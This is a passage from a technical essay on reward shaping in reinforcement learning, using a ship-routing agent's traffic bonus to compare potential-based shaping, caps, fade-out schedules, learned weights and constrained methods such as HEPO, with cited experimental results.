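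The ship-routing agent is far from meeting these conditions. PPO finds good policies but is not guaranteed to find the best one. Neighbouring routes usually have similar depths and dangers, so a designer who knows about one can infer a lot about the next. Marklund and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of similar outcomes, but they still assume that the groups are unrelated to each other. Most of MariNav's score also measures things the designers want, such as saving fuel. The theorem concerns very capable agents with very open-ended choices, and it gives little reason to expect a catastrophe from a small bonus in a routing program.

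The same paper proves that an agent using a proxy with very little information can do better than an uninformed one if it is penalised for moving away from a set of harmless policies. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and penalty strength exist, but gives no method for finding them. Stopping training early is another way to limit an agent, and Marklund and colleagues list *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* by Karwowski and colleagues (2023) among earlier work on limiting optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

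Early stopping works when the true objective rises first and falls later, as it did in those experiments. A shaping term could produce the opposite order. The agent receives the bonus for a busy lane on every move, but sees the advantage of a shorter route only when the ship reaches port. It might learn to follow the lane first and discover the direct route much later. If the direct route has the higher score, as it does at a bonus of 0.139, stopping early would preserve a bias that more training would remove.

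## Shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged

An agent that gets a reward for every move towards its goal, but no penalty for moving away, may collect more reward by circling than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they used this kind of reward, and the agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

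Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the fault with a row of four positions and a goal. Every move loses 1 point, the last move into the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each earlier move to the right. A step to the right then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so an agent that moves back and forth between two positions gains 1 point per round trip. Without discounting or a time limit, doing this for long enough earns more than any route to the goal.

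The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for each move to the left. The agent then loses 2 points on a round trip, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state a score, Φ, called its *potential*. The shaping term for a move is the discounted change in that score:

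F = discount factor × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

They proved that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that any other added reward may make a worse policy the best one unless the designer knows something more about the task. Other bonuses can still leave the best route unchanged. With MariNav's smaller bonus of 0.139 per move, which is not of this form, the 20-move direct route still beats the 30-move lane. But a designer has to check a bonus like that against the routes on each chart, which isn't necessary with a potential.

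### Why every route gets the same total

Suppose a ship makes three moves through cells with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃, and write γ for the discount factor. With discounting, its shaping rewards are

- first move: γΦ₁ − Φ₀
- second move: γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁
- third move: γ³Φ₃ − γ²Φ₂

Each potential that the ship gains on entering a cell disappears again when it leaves. Only the two ends remain, and the total is γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀. For a voyage of N moves, the same cancellation gives

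total shaping reward = γᴺ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the last state has a potential of zero, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(first state), regardless of how long the route is or where it goes. The shaped return of every policy is then its task return plus the same constant, so the ranking of policies and the gaps between them stay the same. This is true even when wind and chance affect the voyage, because the terms cancel on each possible voyage and therefore on average.

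A loop can still look profitable for a while. Suppose the ship starts in a cell with a potential of −40 and sails a six-move loop back to it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping rewards on the loop add up to about 2.3 points. But the shaping reward still to come, which was worth 40 points, now arrives six moves later and is worth only 37.7, so the ship gains nothing overall. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common statement that a cycle earns no shaping reward, since single moves can earn something and only the full total cancels.

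### What happens at the end of an episode

The proof requires the final state to have a potential of zero, a condition designers can easily miss. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One earns a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. From a starting state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state that earns nothing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero makes the agent prefer the state that earns 100.

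Giving no shaping reward on the final move, as Grześ had earlier suggested, doesn't work, because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier, between the states just before the two finishes.

Grześ requires a potential of zero in whatever state an episode stops, even if the same state has its ordinary potential in other episodes, so the rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode. MariNav stops an episode after 100 moves when the port is 20 moves away. If busy cells had a potential of 10 and kept it at that cutoff, a ship that idled in a lane until then would keep about 3.7 points after discounting.

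The rule changes if the learning program treats the time limit as an interruption. Some programs then add an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing. That estimate is for the shaped task, so it already has the last state's potential subtracted from it. The designer should leave the ordinary potential in place so that it cancels the subtraction.

### The frequency term as a potential

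MariNav's frequency term depends on a move between two cells, whereas a potential depends on a single cell, so a designer would first have to convert the term into a potential. The simplest way is to give busy cells a potential of 0.5 and quiet ones 0. The designer could identify busy cells by counting departures from each cell, as Spadon and colleagues do to find shipping lanes.

The port is 20 moves away by the direct route and 30 by the lane, and the potential is 0 at both the start and the port. Without discounting, the ship gains 0.5 when it enters the lane, gains nothing while sailing along it, and loses 0.5 when it leaves for the port, for a total of zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ship gains 0.495 on entering, loses 0.005 on each move along the lane, and loses 0.5 on the last move. After discounting, these amounts also add up to zero.

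| Frequency term | Direct route | Busy lane | Direct route, discounted | Busy lane, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 18.2 | 6.9 |
| Bonus of 0.5 per move in the lane | 20 | 25 | 18.2 | 19.9 |
| Potential of 0.5 in the lane | 20 | 10 | 18.2 | 6.9 |
| Potential of 50 in the lane | 20 | 10 | 18.2 | 6.9 |

When the traffic term is in potential form, the lane loses its advantage. Making the potential a hundred times larger still doesn't make even one extra move worthwhile.

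If the frequency term was only a learning aid, its designers should want a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The traffic data can still draw an untrained agent towards water that ships use, but the other reward terms determine the best route.

If the term was a proxy for safety, converting it to potential form removes the protection along with the bias. In the earlier example of a shortcut past a shoal, a bonus of 0.5 per move kept the ship on the longer, safer route. With the bonus in potential form, that route loses 4 points and the shortcut loses 3, so an agent that optimises the reward perfectly will take the shortcut, even if the potential came from a perfect chart of the rocks.

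Vaidheeswaran and colleagues list potential-based shaping among the methods that could balance efficiency, safety and compliance in a principled way. It can't do that by itself, because it never changes which policy is best. A designer who wants safety has to include it in the task reward, for example as a penalty for each move through doubtful water, and can then use a potential to guide learning.

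Converting a bonus by hand, as above, loses some detail, because a cell's potential can't record which exit ships usually take. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) offer a method that converts an exploration bonus automatically. According to Bahrpeyma, the method's potential for a state is the discounted total bonus the agent expects to collect from then on under its current policy. In two small test environments, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. The method should also work for a traffic bonus, with the same loss of any safety that bonus stood for.

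### MariNav's progress term is almost a potential

MariNav already has a term that looks potential-based. Its progress reward is 2 × (D − D′), where D and D′ are the distances to port before and after a move. If the potential is −2D, the exact formula with a discount factor of 0.99 gives

F = 2 × (D − D′) + 0.02 × D′

MariNav leaves out the last part. A ship that moves from 20 cells away to 19 earns 2 points, but would earn 2.38 under the exact formula.

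MariNav's version is exact without discounting, because the part it leaves out is then zero. Once rewards are discounted, leaving that part out makes the timing of a detour matter. The exact formula gives every completed voyage from 20 cells away a discounted total of 40. MariNav's version gives 36.4 on the direct route and 32.9 on the lane if the lane's ten sideways moves come first, because they delay all the progress.

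This can reverse the order of two routes. Take a 30-move route with its ten sideways moves at the start and a 31-move route with eleven sideways moves halfway. If only progress and the base penalty count, the longer route scores 7.8 and the shorter one 6.9. Under the exact formula, the shorter route scores 14.0 and the longer one 13.2, which is the right order if progress is only meant to help the agent learn. The distortion is much smaller than the one a bonus of 0.5 can cause, and in these examples it never makes the direct route lose to a longer one. It is also easy to remove, because the program already computes both distances.

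### An unchanged optimum can still be harder to learn

The theorem concerns the return of a whole episode and which policy is best, regardless of training. A learning agent has a limited number of episodes and adjusts its policy after individual rewards, so two reward functions with the same best policy can lead it to behave very differently.

Many learning methods keep a table of *Q-values*, which estimate the return that follows each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that learn this way. One receives shaping rewards based on a potential Φ. The other receives no shaping rewards, but its Q-values start out higher by the value of Φ in each state. Given the same experience, both agents make the same corrections to their tables. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided that the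 choice depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, as it does in most common methods.

A potential is therefore an initial guess about how promising each state is, which the agent can correct with experience. With a traffic potential, the initial guess is that busy water is good. But a bonus per move is part of the reward the agent is trying to earn, so experience doesn't remove it.

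Wiewiora cites earlier work in which an agent that starts with estimates that are too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal even once. An agent that starts with estimates that are too high does much better in tasks without randomness, because it keeps trying actions until their results lower the estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence holds when the estimates are stored in a table and shouldn't be assumed for neural networks.

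Even a perfectly accurate potential doesn't guarantee fast learning, because the agent's initial Q-values also matter. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) set each state's potential to the highest return obtainable from it, on a 25 by 25 grid. The best action in every state then has a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other action has a negative one. An agent whose Q-values all started at 0 learned the task quickly, but when they started at 1 or −1, it didn't settle on a good policy within 100,000 training steps. At 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all. At −1, whichever action it tries first looks like an improvement, so it tends to repeat poor actions.

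Their remedy is to offset the initial estimates by adding a constant to the potential of every state except those that end an episode. This doesn't change the preferences between ordinary states, but it can make every ending look much better or much worse than before. They also point out that no constant prevents discounting from outweighing a small improvement. If the agent moves from a cell with a potential of 10 to one with 10.1, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 10.1 − 10, or −0.001, so it loses slightly by moving to a better cell. With negative potentials, some small steps backwards are rewarded.

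### What happened in 160 training runs

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how much these effects matter for PPO, the algorithm that MariNav uses. They trained agents on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both, the agent starts in one corner of a nine-by-nine grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. The way is blocked except for one opening, by a wall in SimpleCrossing and by a line of lava in LavaCrossing. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, which is higher the sooner the agent arrives.

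The map changes every episode, and the agent has no memory. It sees only a patch of seven by seven cells or, in half the tests, five by five. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept everything except the reward the same and compared these versions:

- no shaping
- a potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal
- a potential equal to minus the length of the shortest open path to the goal
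- a one-way bonus for getting closer in a straight line, with no penalty for moving away

They scaled both distances so that the potential was −1 at the start and trained ten agents for three million steps in each condition. The table gives the success rate averaged over training and, in brackets, how many of the ten agents never learned the task.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-way bonus |
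|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) | not tested |
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) | not tested |

None of the 20 agents with the one-way bonus learned either task. They had the same information about distance as the agents with the straight-line potential, but nearly all of their test episodes ended in loops, like the bicycle's. Stepping back and forth between two cells takes six actions including turns, and repeating this forever can earn about 2 points after discounting, roughly what an agent gets for going to the goal. These agents also died in lava least often early in training, in 7.7% of episodes, presumably because they spent their time circling elsewhere.

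The shortest-path potential helped on LavaCrossing. Without shaping, agents soon learned to avoid the lava but often failed to find the opening that the shortest path goes through, and 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended on the near side. The improvement over no shaping was barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but much clearer with the smaller view (p = 0.007).

Part of this gain may come from extra information. The researchers calculated the shortest path from a full map that the agent never saw, and they didn't test an agent that received the distance as an input but had no shaping. MariNav's progress term could add information in the same way, since it uses path lengths through a graph that isn't among the agent's eight inputs.

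The straight-line potential never clearly helped, and on SimpleCrossing with the smaller view it slowed learning significantly. A straight line to the goal often runs into the wall.

The straight-line potential also increased the share of episodes that ended in lava. During the first 500,000 steps on LavaCrossing, that share rose from 22.5% without shaping to 53.3% with the larger view, and from 18.7% to 58.2% with the smaller view. The shortest-path potential increased it less, to 28.9% and 43.0% respectively.

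The rule that protects the best policy helps to explain these deaths. The potentials are negative everywhere except where an episode ends, and lava ends an episode. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode the agent gets the same shaping total whether it dies in lava or reaches the goal, so lava is never the best choice. But an agent that has hardly ever reached the goal hasn't learned what reward it loses by dying. The straight line probably did more harm than the shortest path because it often leads into the lava.

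Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried to discourage agents from entering risky cells by lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 next to the lava. Learning didn't improve, and the early death rate was 56.3%, slightly higher than without the change. Lowering the potential beside the lava increases the reward for the final step into it, because the potential still rises to zero. It may also discourage agents from using the opening, which has lava on either side. A designer who lowered a ship's potential near shoals would have the same problem if running aground ended the voyage.

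The three failures on SimpleCrossing are harder to explain. All three agents had the shortest-path potential and the smaller view, and they went round in loops until time ran out. Their shaping reward includes a small positive amount on every step, even when they stand still, because the potential is negative and discounting shrinks it. When rewards are summed without discounting, their timed-out episodes earned 2.51 to 2.77 points, and episodes that reached the goal earned 2.11 to 2.14. With discounting, reaching the goal earns more, but PPO estimates the value of actions partly from shorter stretches of an episode, so the agents might have learned to collect the small rewards.

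Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by raising every potential by 1 except at the end of an episode, so that standing still brought a small penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, so the small positive reward can't be the whole cause. They suggest two other possible causes, which they didn't test. An agent with a narrow view may be unable to estimate its future shaping rewards, which depend on its position on the full map, or the software's rescaling of rewards may have disrupted training. Ten agents per condition are too few to show how common the failure is.

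These results come from two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, which the researchers didn't adjust for each reward, so a better-tuned agent might avoid some of the failures. The one-way bonus is the strongest result because all 20 runs had the same outcome, which can be predicted by arithmetic. Learning speed with a true potential varied far more from case to case, and *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal gains on a humanoid robot.

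### Potentials from language and vision models

When designers have no map from which to calculate a shortest path, they can base the potential on an AI model's judgement of how close the agent is to finishing, as two papers from 2026 do. Huang and colleagues found that an agent can do badly when such a model directly rewards the wrong behaviour. When the judgement is used as a potential, errors in it can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

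In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give a vision-language model pairs of images from a simulated robot task and ask which image is closer to a goal described in words. They train a network on the answers and use its output as the potential. Because mistakes are less dangerous in a potential, they can use a small, cheap model, and its less accurate answers still sped up learning. They keep the potential below 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1, so that the last step into the goal always has a positive reward. The theorem doesn't require this, but without it an agent could learn early on to avoid finishing.

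In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. They tested the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged on a task with three states, using four sets of potentials, one 10 to 20 times as large as the task's rewards. The same policy was best with all four sets, even though the largest potentials changed its total reward from 0.90 to −5.05.

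Their proof has a gap when the subgoal changes. On the move that completes a subgoal, their formula adds the new state's score for the old subgoal. On the next move it subtracts the same state's score for the new subgoal, which may be much lower, so the two don't cancel. If the scores are 1 and 0, the agent keeps almost a full point each time it completes a subgoal. It could collect that point repeatedly if the planner kept setting subgoals the agent had already reached, much as the bicycle agent was rewarded on every lap. The three-state test has no changing subgoals, so it couldn't reveal the problem. Scoring the new state for the new subgoal on arrival fixes this, because the amounts added and subtracted then cancel.

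## Weights, caps, schedules and constraints that keep a term subordinate

A designer may leave the frequency term in the reward as a bonus rather than convert it to a potential, either because potentials can slow learning or because the term is meant to provide some safety. The designer must then limit the bonus's influence in another way.

### Limits per move and per voyage

A small weight and a cap on the bonus per move both limit how fast the bonus accumulates. The designer can calculate the limit from the largest acceptable detour ratio. If a ship should sail at most 5% farther to stay in busy water, the bonus must be no more than 1 − 1/1.05, or about 0.048 per move.

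Neither of these limits the total bonus, which keeps growing as the voyage gets longer. Capping the bonus per voyage does limit it, as does letting the ship earn it only once. The table shows how many extra moves a route along a busy lane can take and still score higher than a direct route with no bonus. The scores include only MariNav's progress, base and frequency terms, without discounting.

| Limit on the bonus | Extra moves, direct route of 20 | Extra moves, direct route of 100 |
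|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per move | 19 | 99 |
| 0.05 per move | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 per move, up to 3 per voyage | 2 | 2 |
| 3 for entering the lane, once per voyage | 2 | 2 |

If the route term is capped at a total of 3 points, an agent that optimises perfectly can't lose more than 3 points of task return, however long the voyage is. Without a cap, at 0.5 points per move, the general bound was 50 points.

A cap per voyage suits a learning aid better than a safety proxy. At 0.5 per move, a ship reaches the 3-point cap after six moves along the lane. It could then cut across a shoal and still receive the same bonus as a ship that never left the lane. The agent also can't tell from MariNav's eight inputs whether it has reached the cap, so the same move in the same place would sometimes earn a bonus and sometimes not. The designer should add the amount already earned to the inputs.

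Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions for small grid worlds and then trained agents with PPO. In one task the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the generated functions added 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles. Fifty steps forward earned a full point, as much as the agent could get for finishing. The agent completed the task only about 5% of the time, hardly better than the 2.3% for agents with no shaping. A reward function that people had designed and tuned for the same task reached 100%, so shaping could work here.

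The reward functions in this study can remember what has happened during an episode, so they can reward a milestone, such as picking up the key, only once. Wang and colleagues point out that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which behaviour the agent prefers. For example, a ship that gets 3 points for entering the lane will go up to two moves out of its way to touch it. Their main experiments compare ways of prompting the language model and don't test one-time bonuses against repeated ones, so the case for one-time bonuses rests mostly on arithmetic like this.

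Another option is to let the language model revise its own reward function after a short training run. Revision with warnings about common mistakes, including bonuses that accumulate, reached 97.6% on the key-and-door task, compared with 58.3% for a single attempt without the warnings. When both versions received the same warnings, none of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks showed a statistically significant benefit from revising. Warning the model beforehand may therefore achieve much of the gain.

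Trial and error often fails to find a weight that works across tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried a novelty bonus at three weights. On a small version of the key-and-door task, agents succeeded 100% of the time at a weight of 0.01, 14.8% at 0.1 and 4.5% at 0.5. Agents without the bonus succeeded 99.8% of the time, so the smallest weight did no harm but had little room to help. On the larger version, where agents needed help, no weight raised the success rate above 1%.

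*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with a novelty bonus in Atari games. A bonus about as large as the task reward helped a lot in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*. Across 61 games, agents trained with the bonus at a single weight beat agents trained on the game score alone only 49% of the time.

### Using traffic only to break ties

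A stricter rule is to ignore traffic unless two routes have the same task return, and then choose the busier one. This protects the task optimum completely, because the agent never gives up task return for a bonus.

If traffic only breaks ties, it rarely matters, because two routes will almost never have exactly equal returns once fuel and wind enter the calculation. The designer can allow a tolerance, so that the agent picks the busiest route within, say, half a point of the best. This limits the loss to half a point if the tolerance applies to the whole route, but the losses add up if it applies to each move separately. In the simple version of MariNav's reward, a sideways move loses exactly 1 point compared with the best move, so an agent with a tolerance of 1 point per move could keep going sideways and never reach port.

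Ties are also hard to recognise when the agent has to estimate returns from experience. Suppose one route is better by 1 point on average, but the return on a single voyage varies with the weather, with a standard deviation of 5 points. After 25 voyages on each route, the worse route has a 24% chance of showing the higher average. After 100 voyages on each, the chance is still about 8%. Widening the tolerance to cover this uncertainty will make the agent accept worse routes, but if the tolerance stays narrow, the routes it considers may depend on chance.

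A tie-breaker provides very little safety. In the earlier shoal example, a tie-breaker with a tolerance of half a point would let the ship take the shortcut every time, because that route is one move shorter.

### Fading the bonus out

If the bonus is only a learning aid, the designer can start with a large weight and reduce it to zero by the end of training. The agent's objective is then the task reward alone, so the direct route is again the best one.

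Even after the bonus disappears, the agent may not find the direct route. Training makes a policy less random as it settles on actions that work, so by then the agent may hardly ever leave the lane. Suppose it has to make five unusual moves in a row before the direct route starts to look better, and it makes each with a probability of 5%. It will make all five in about one voyage in 3.2 million, but MariNav's ten million training steps amount to only about 330,000 voyages of 30 moves. MariNav's progress term would probably make the route easier to find because it rewards even the first move towards port, whereas an agent rewarded only on arrival has no such help.

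Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more careful way of fading out guidance, which they call HuRL. The designer supplies a *heuristic*, h, which here means a guess of how much return the agent can get from each state onwards. A number λ between 0 and 1 controls how much the agent relies on its own experience instead of the guess. It learns from

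reward = task reward + (1 − λ) × γ × h(next state)

discount factor = λ × γ

where γ is the original discount factor. At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent looks only one move ahead and trusts the guess for everything after that. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, the new discount factor is about 0.94, which shortens the period the agent effectively plans for from about 100 moves to about 17. Shorter problems take less experience to learn. During training, λ rises towards 1 and the guess loses its influence.

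Their main theorem splits the task return that the agent falls short of into two parts:

shortfall = regret + bias

The *regret* arises because the agent hasn't learned the altered task perfectly, and the *bias* arises because the altered task differs from the real one. A low λ tends to reduce the regret by making the altered task easier, but it can increase the bias if the guesses are bad. The bias disappears when λ reaches 1, or at any λ if the guesses are perfect. Adding the same number to every guess changes neither the regret nor the bias, so only the differences between the guesses for different states matter.

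A fade-out can correct the objective without correcting the policy. An agent that is still following the 30-move lane when λ reaches 1 has no bias left, but it has 10 points of regret, ignoring discounting.

In a small example from the same paper, an agent moves along a row of ten cells. The best policy always goes right, past an early penalty, but a short-sighted agent turns left for a small reward nearby. At λ = 0.5, the agent failed to find the best policy when Cheng and colleagues based the guess on the short-sighted policy's returns, but succeeded when they used the returns of a policy that moved at random. Random movement earned less from the starting cell, but its returns rose and fell along the row in roughly the same pattern as the best policy's. By the same reasoning, records of competent captains who all made the same short-sighted choice could mislead an agent more than records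 of aimless ones.

Overestimates do the most harm because they can draw the agent to states that are worse than they look. Huang and colleagues' bound for incorrect rewards builds on this part of the theory. A traffic count is also prone to such overestimates. It isn't an estimate of return, so a designer would have to convert it into one before using HuRL.

In tests on five simulated robots, HuRL generally learned faster than the standard algorithm it was built on. On a robot arm that got no useful reward until it reached its target, the standard algorithm struggled with and without a potential, while HuRL soon reached the best performance. But the gain was minor on one robot, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that HuRL settled on a worse solution on a swimming robot. On a hopping robot, the best schedule kept λ close to 0.95 throughout, so the guidance hardly faded, and fixed values above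 0.98 gave worse results. Removing the guidance would have removed the bias but made the task harder, and the agent did better with a little bias.

A fixed schedule also can't respond to what the agent has learned. Chen and colleagues found that steadily reducing a novelty bonus over training worked better than keeping it constant, but their own method, which adjusts the bonus's relative weight during training, beat the steady reduction 59% of the time. In some Atari games, their method increased that weight late in training, and in *Carnival* the increase coincided with a jump in the score.

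### Learning the weight from the task reward

Instead of choosing a weight, the designer can let a second learning process adjust it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give the shaping term a separate weight for each combination of state and action:

reward = task reward + weight(state, action) × shaping term

Training alternates between two levels. At the lower level, the agent improves its policy on this combined reward. At the upper level, the program adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy should earn more task reward. It is hard to work out how changing a weight would alter the policy, and Hu and colleagues compare three approximations. The first gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so that the program can calculate their effect directly. The second traces their effect through the latest policy update, and the third traces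 it through all the updates so far.

Hu and colleagues tested this on a cart that has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. When the shaping term rewarded pushes that straightened the pole, the average weights stayed positive, rising from 1 to 1.5 with one method and to 1.8 with another. They then reversed the term so that it penalised straightening the pole. Adding this term without a learned weight left the agent performing badly throughout training. With learned weights, agents trained by two of the methods kept the pole up for close to 180 steps, and by the third for about 130. The weights had become negative, so the term once again rewarded straightening the pole.

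A single learned weight worked even better in both of these tests, because the term was either helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. The single weight did worse when the term helped while the pole leaned one way and hurt while it leaned the other. A frequency term probably resembles this mixed case, since traffic may be a good guide in a narrow channel but a poor one in open water.

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two levels in a method called BARFI. The method learns an extra reward, as well as weights for the task reward and the shaping term in each state. It also learns the discount factor, with a penalty for high values. The penalty favours rewards that quickly signal whether an action was good, because an agent with a low discount factor can learn only from rewards that arrive soon.

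In one test of BARFI, the agent gets 100 points for reaching the corner of a grid and 50 each time it enters the centre, which encourages it to keep circling there. BARFI learned a weight that penalised entering the centre. In two other tests, the shaping term rewarded actions that matched a known policy or, in one case, high speed. The table gives the average scores. The highest possible score is 500 for balancing the pole and about 1 for driving an underpowered car up a hill.

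| How the terms are combined | Pole, bonus for a good policy | Pole, bonus for a bad policy | Car, bonus for a good policy | Car, bonus for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple addition | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Discounted change in the bonus | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the pole task, learning the weights lost about 12 points when the bonus was good and prevented a loss of more than 460 when it was bad. The bottom row is weak evidence about true potentials, because these bonuses depended on the agent's actions and the usual guarantee covers scores for states. An agent that keeps choosing good actions gets the same bonus each time, so the discounted change in the bonus is slightly negative, which penalises the agent for doing well.

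This protection has other drawbacks. The program needs enough task reward to judge the weights, so it can't judge them if the agent never reaches its goal. BARFI first trains the agent on the plain sum of the rewards, and a bad bonus has its full effect during this warm-up period. The reward also keeps changing while the agent learns. Bahrpeyma lists the relation between how fast a reward adapts and how stably the agent learns as an unresolved problem.

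Learned weights are the wrong tool for a safety proxy, even when they work well. Hu and colleagues tested them on simulated robots, using a shaping term that limited the force in the robot's joints. An earlier study had introduced this limit as a safety constraint, but Hu and colleagues said they were interested only in whether the method increased the task reward. On a hopping and a walking robot, the learned weights raised the force because the limit was preventing a higher score. Applied to MariNav, the method would treat a preference for safe lanes the same way. The task reward doesn't include groundings, so whenever a busy lane took longer, the program would learn to reduce the bonus for using it or make that bonus negative.

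### Requiring the agent to do well on the task

A constraint sets a minimum for task return and lets the agent collect as much bonus as it likes above that minimum. Lee and colleagues use this idea in a method called Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO). With J again for task return and H for the return from the shaping terms, which they call the heuristic reward, HEPO's objective is

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

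where π is the policy that the designer will use and π_H is a second policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. The main policy has to do at least as well on the task as an agent that follows the hints and nothing else.

Standard learning algorithms can't handle such a constraint directly, so HEPO turns it into a weight that changes during training. The main policy maximises

(1 + α) × J(π) + H(π)

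where α is a multiplier that never goes below zero. After each round of training, the program updates it:

new α = old α − step size × [J(π) − J(π_H)]

If the main policy is behind the heuristic policy on the task, the bracket is negative and α rises, which gives the task reward more weight. If the main policy is ahead, α falls and the heuristic reward counts for more again. The designer doesn't have to choose a fixed weight, though the step size still matters.

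Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Each policy collects half of the new episodes.
2. Both policies learn from all of the episodes, the main one with the combined reward and the other with the heuristic reward. A correction accounts for the fact that another policy chose some of the actions.
3. The program estimates which policy is doing better on the task and adjusts α.

HEPO's two policies share their data, so it needs no more experience than ordinary PPO, but it has to keep both policies in memory. Lee and colleagues say this memory requirement could be an obstacle with large language models.

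HEPO was tested on 29 simulated robot tasks, nine from the IsaacGym collection and 20 that involve two robot hands. Experts had already put a lot of work into the heuristic rewards for these tasks. HEPO did better on the task than training on the heuristic reward alone 62% of the time. The advantage is statistically significant but not overwhelming, and the figure doesn't measure how large the differences were. None of the other methods improved on the heuristic reward alone. A fixed sum of task and heuristic rewards did slightly worse, and potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward by itself.

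The benefit was much clearer when the heuristic rewards were worse. Lee and colleagues gave 12 graduate students, with varying experience of machine learning and robotics, a short time to write a reward function for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet. They trained agents with each of the 12 functions. A score of 1 matches PPO trained with the experts' reward, and a score of 0 is no better than random actions. The scores are averages of the middle half of the runs.

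| Method | Score | Chance of beating heuristic-only training |
|---|---|---|
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.44 | 50% |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 33% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |

HEPO scored significantly higher with nine of the 12 functions. Some of the students' mistakes were in the weights. For example, one function penalised large movements with a weight of 1 where the experts had used 7.5. Two functions had a sign reversed and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

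The zero for potential-based shaping is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that the best policy stays the same. The task reward was 1 for opening the cabinet and 0 otherwise, and an agent that never opens it learns nothing about the best policy. Lee and colleagues also used the students' rewards as potentials, and a potential designed for the purpose might have done better. The experiment shows that HEPO can cope with many kinds of bad reward, but all 12 functions were for the same task, so the result may not hold on others.

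HEPO builds on an earlier method by Chen and colleagues, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which sets a higher minimum:

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) = the highest possible J

Every policy that meets this constraint has the same J, so in EIPO, too, the bonus only breaks ties. In practice nobody knows the highest possible J, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses that policy's return instead. It alternates between the two policies when collecting experience and adjusts a multiplier much as HEPO does.

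In the Atari games, EIPO with a novelty bonus beat training on the game score alone 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues also tested it in a small maze with a reward at the top and objects along the bottom that moved every episode. The objects always looked new, so an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus kept wandering along the bottom. EIPO's multiplier first fell, which encouraged exploration, and then rose after the agent found the reward.

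On the robot tasks, EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone but no better than training on the heuristic reward alone. Task rewards there are often sparse, so the policy trained only on them was poor, and the minimum based on its performance was too low to be useful. When Lee and colleagues put EIPO's kind of minimum into HEPO, HEPO did notably worse.

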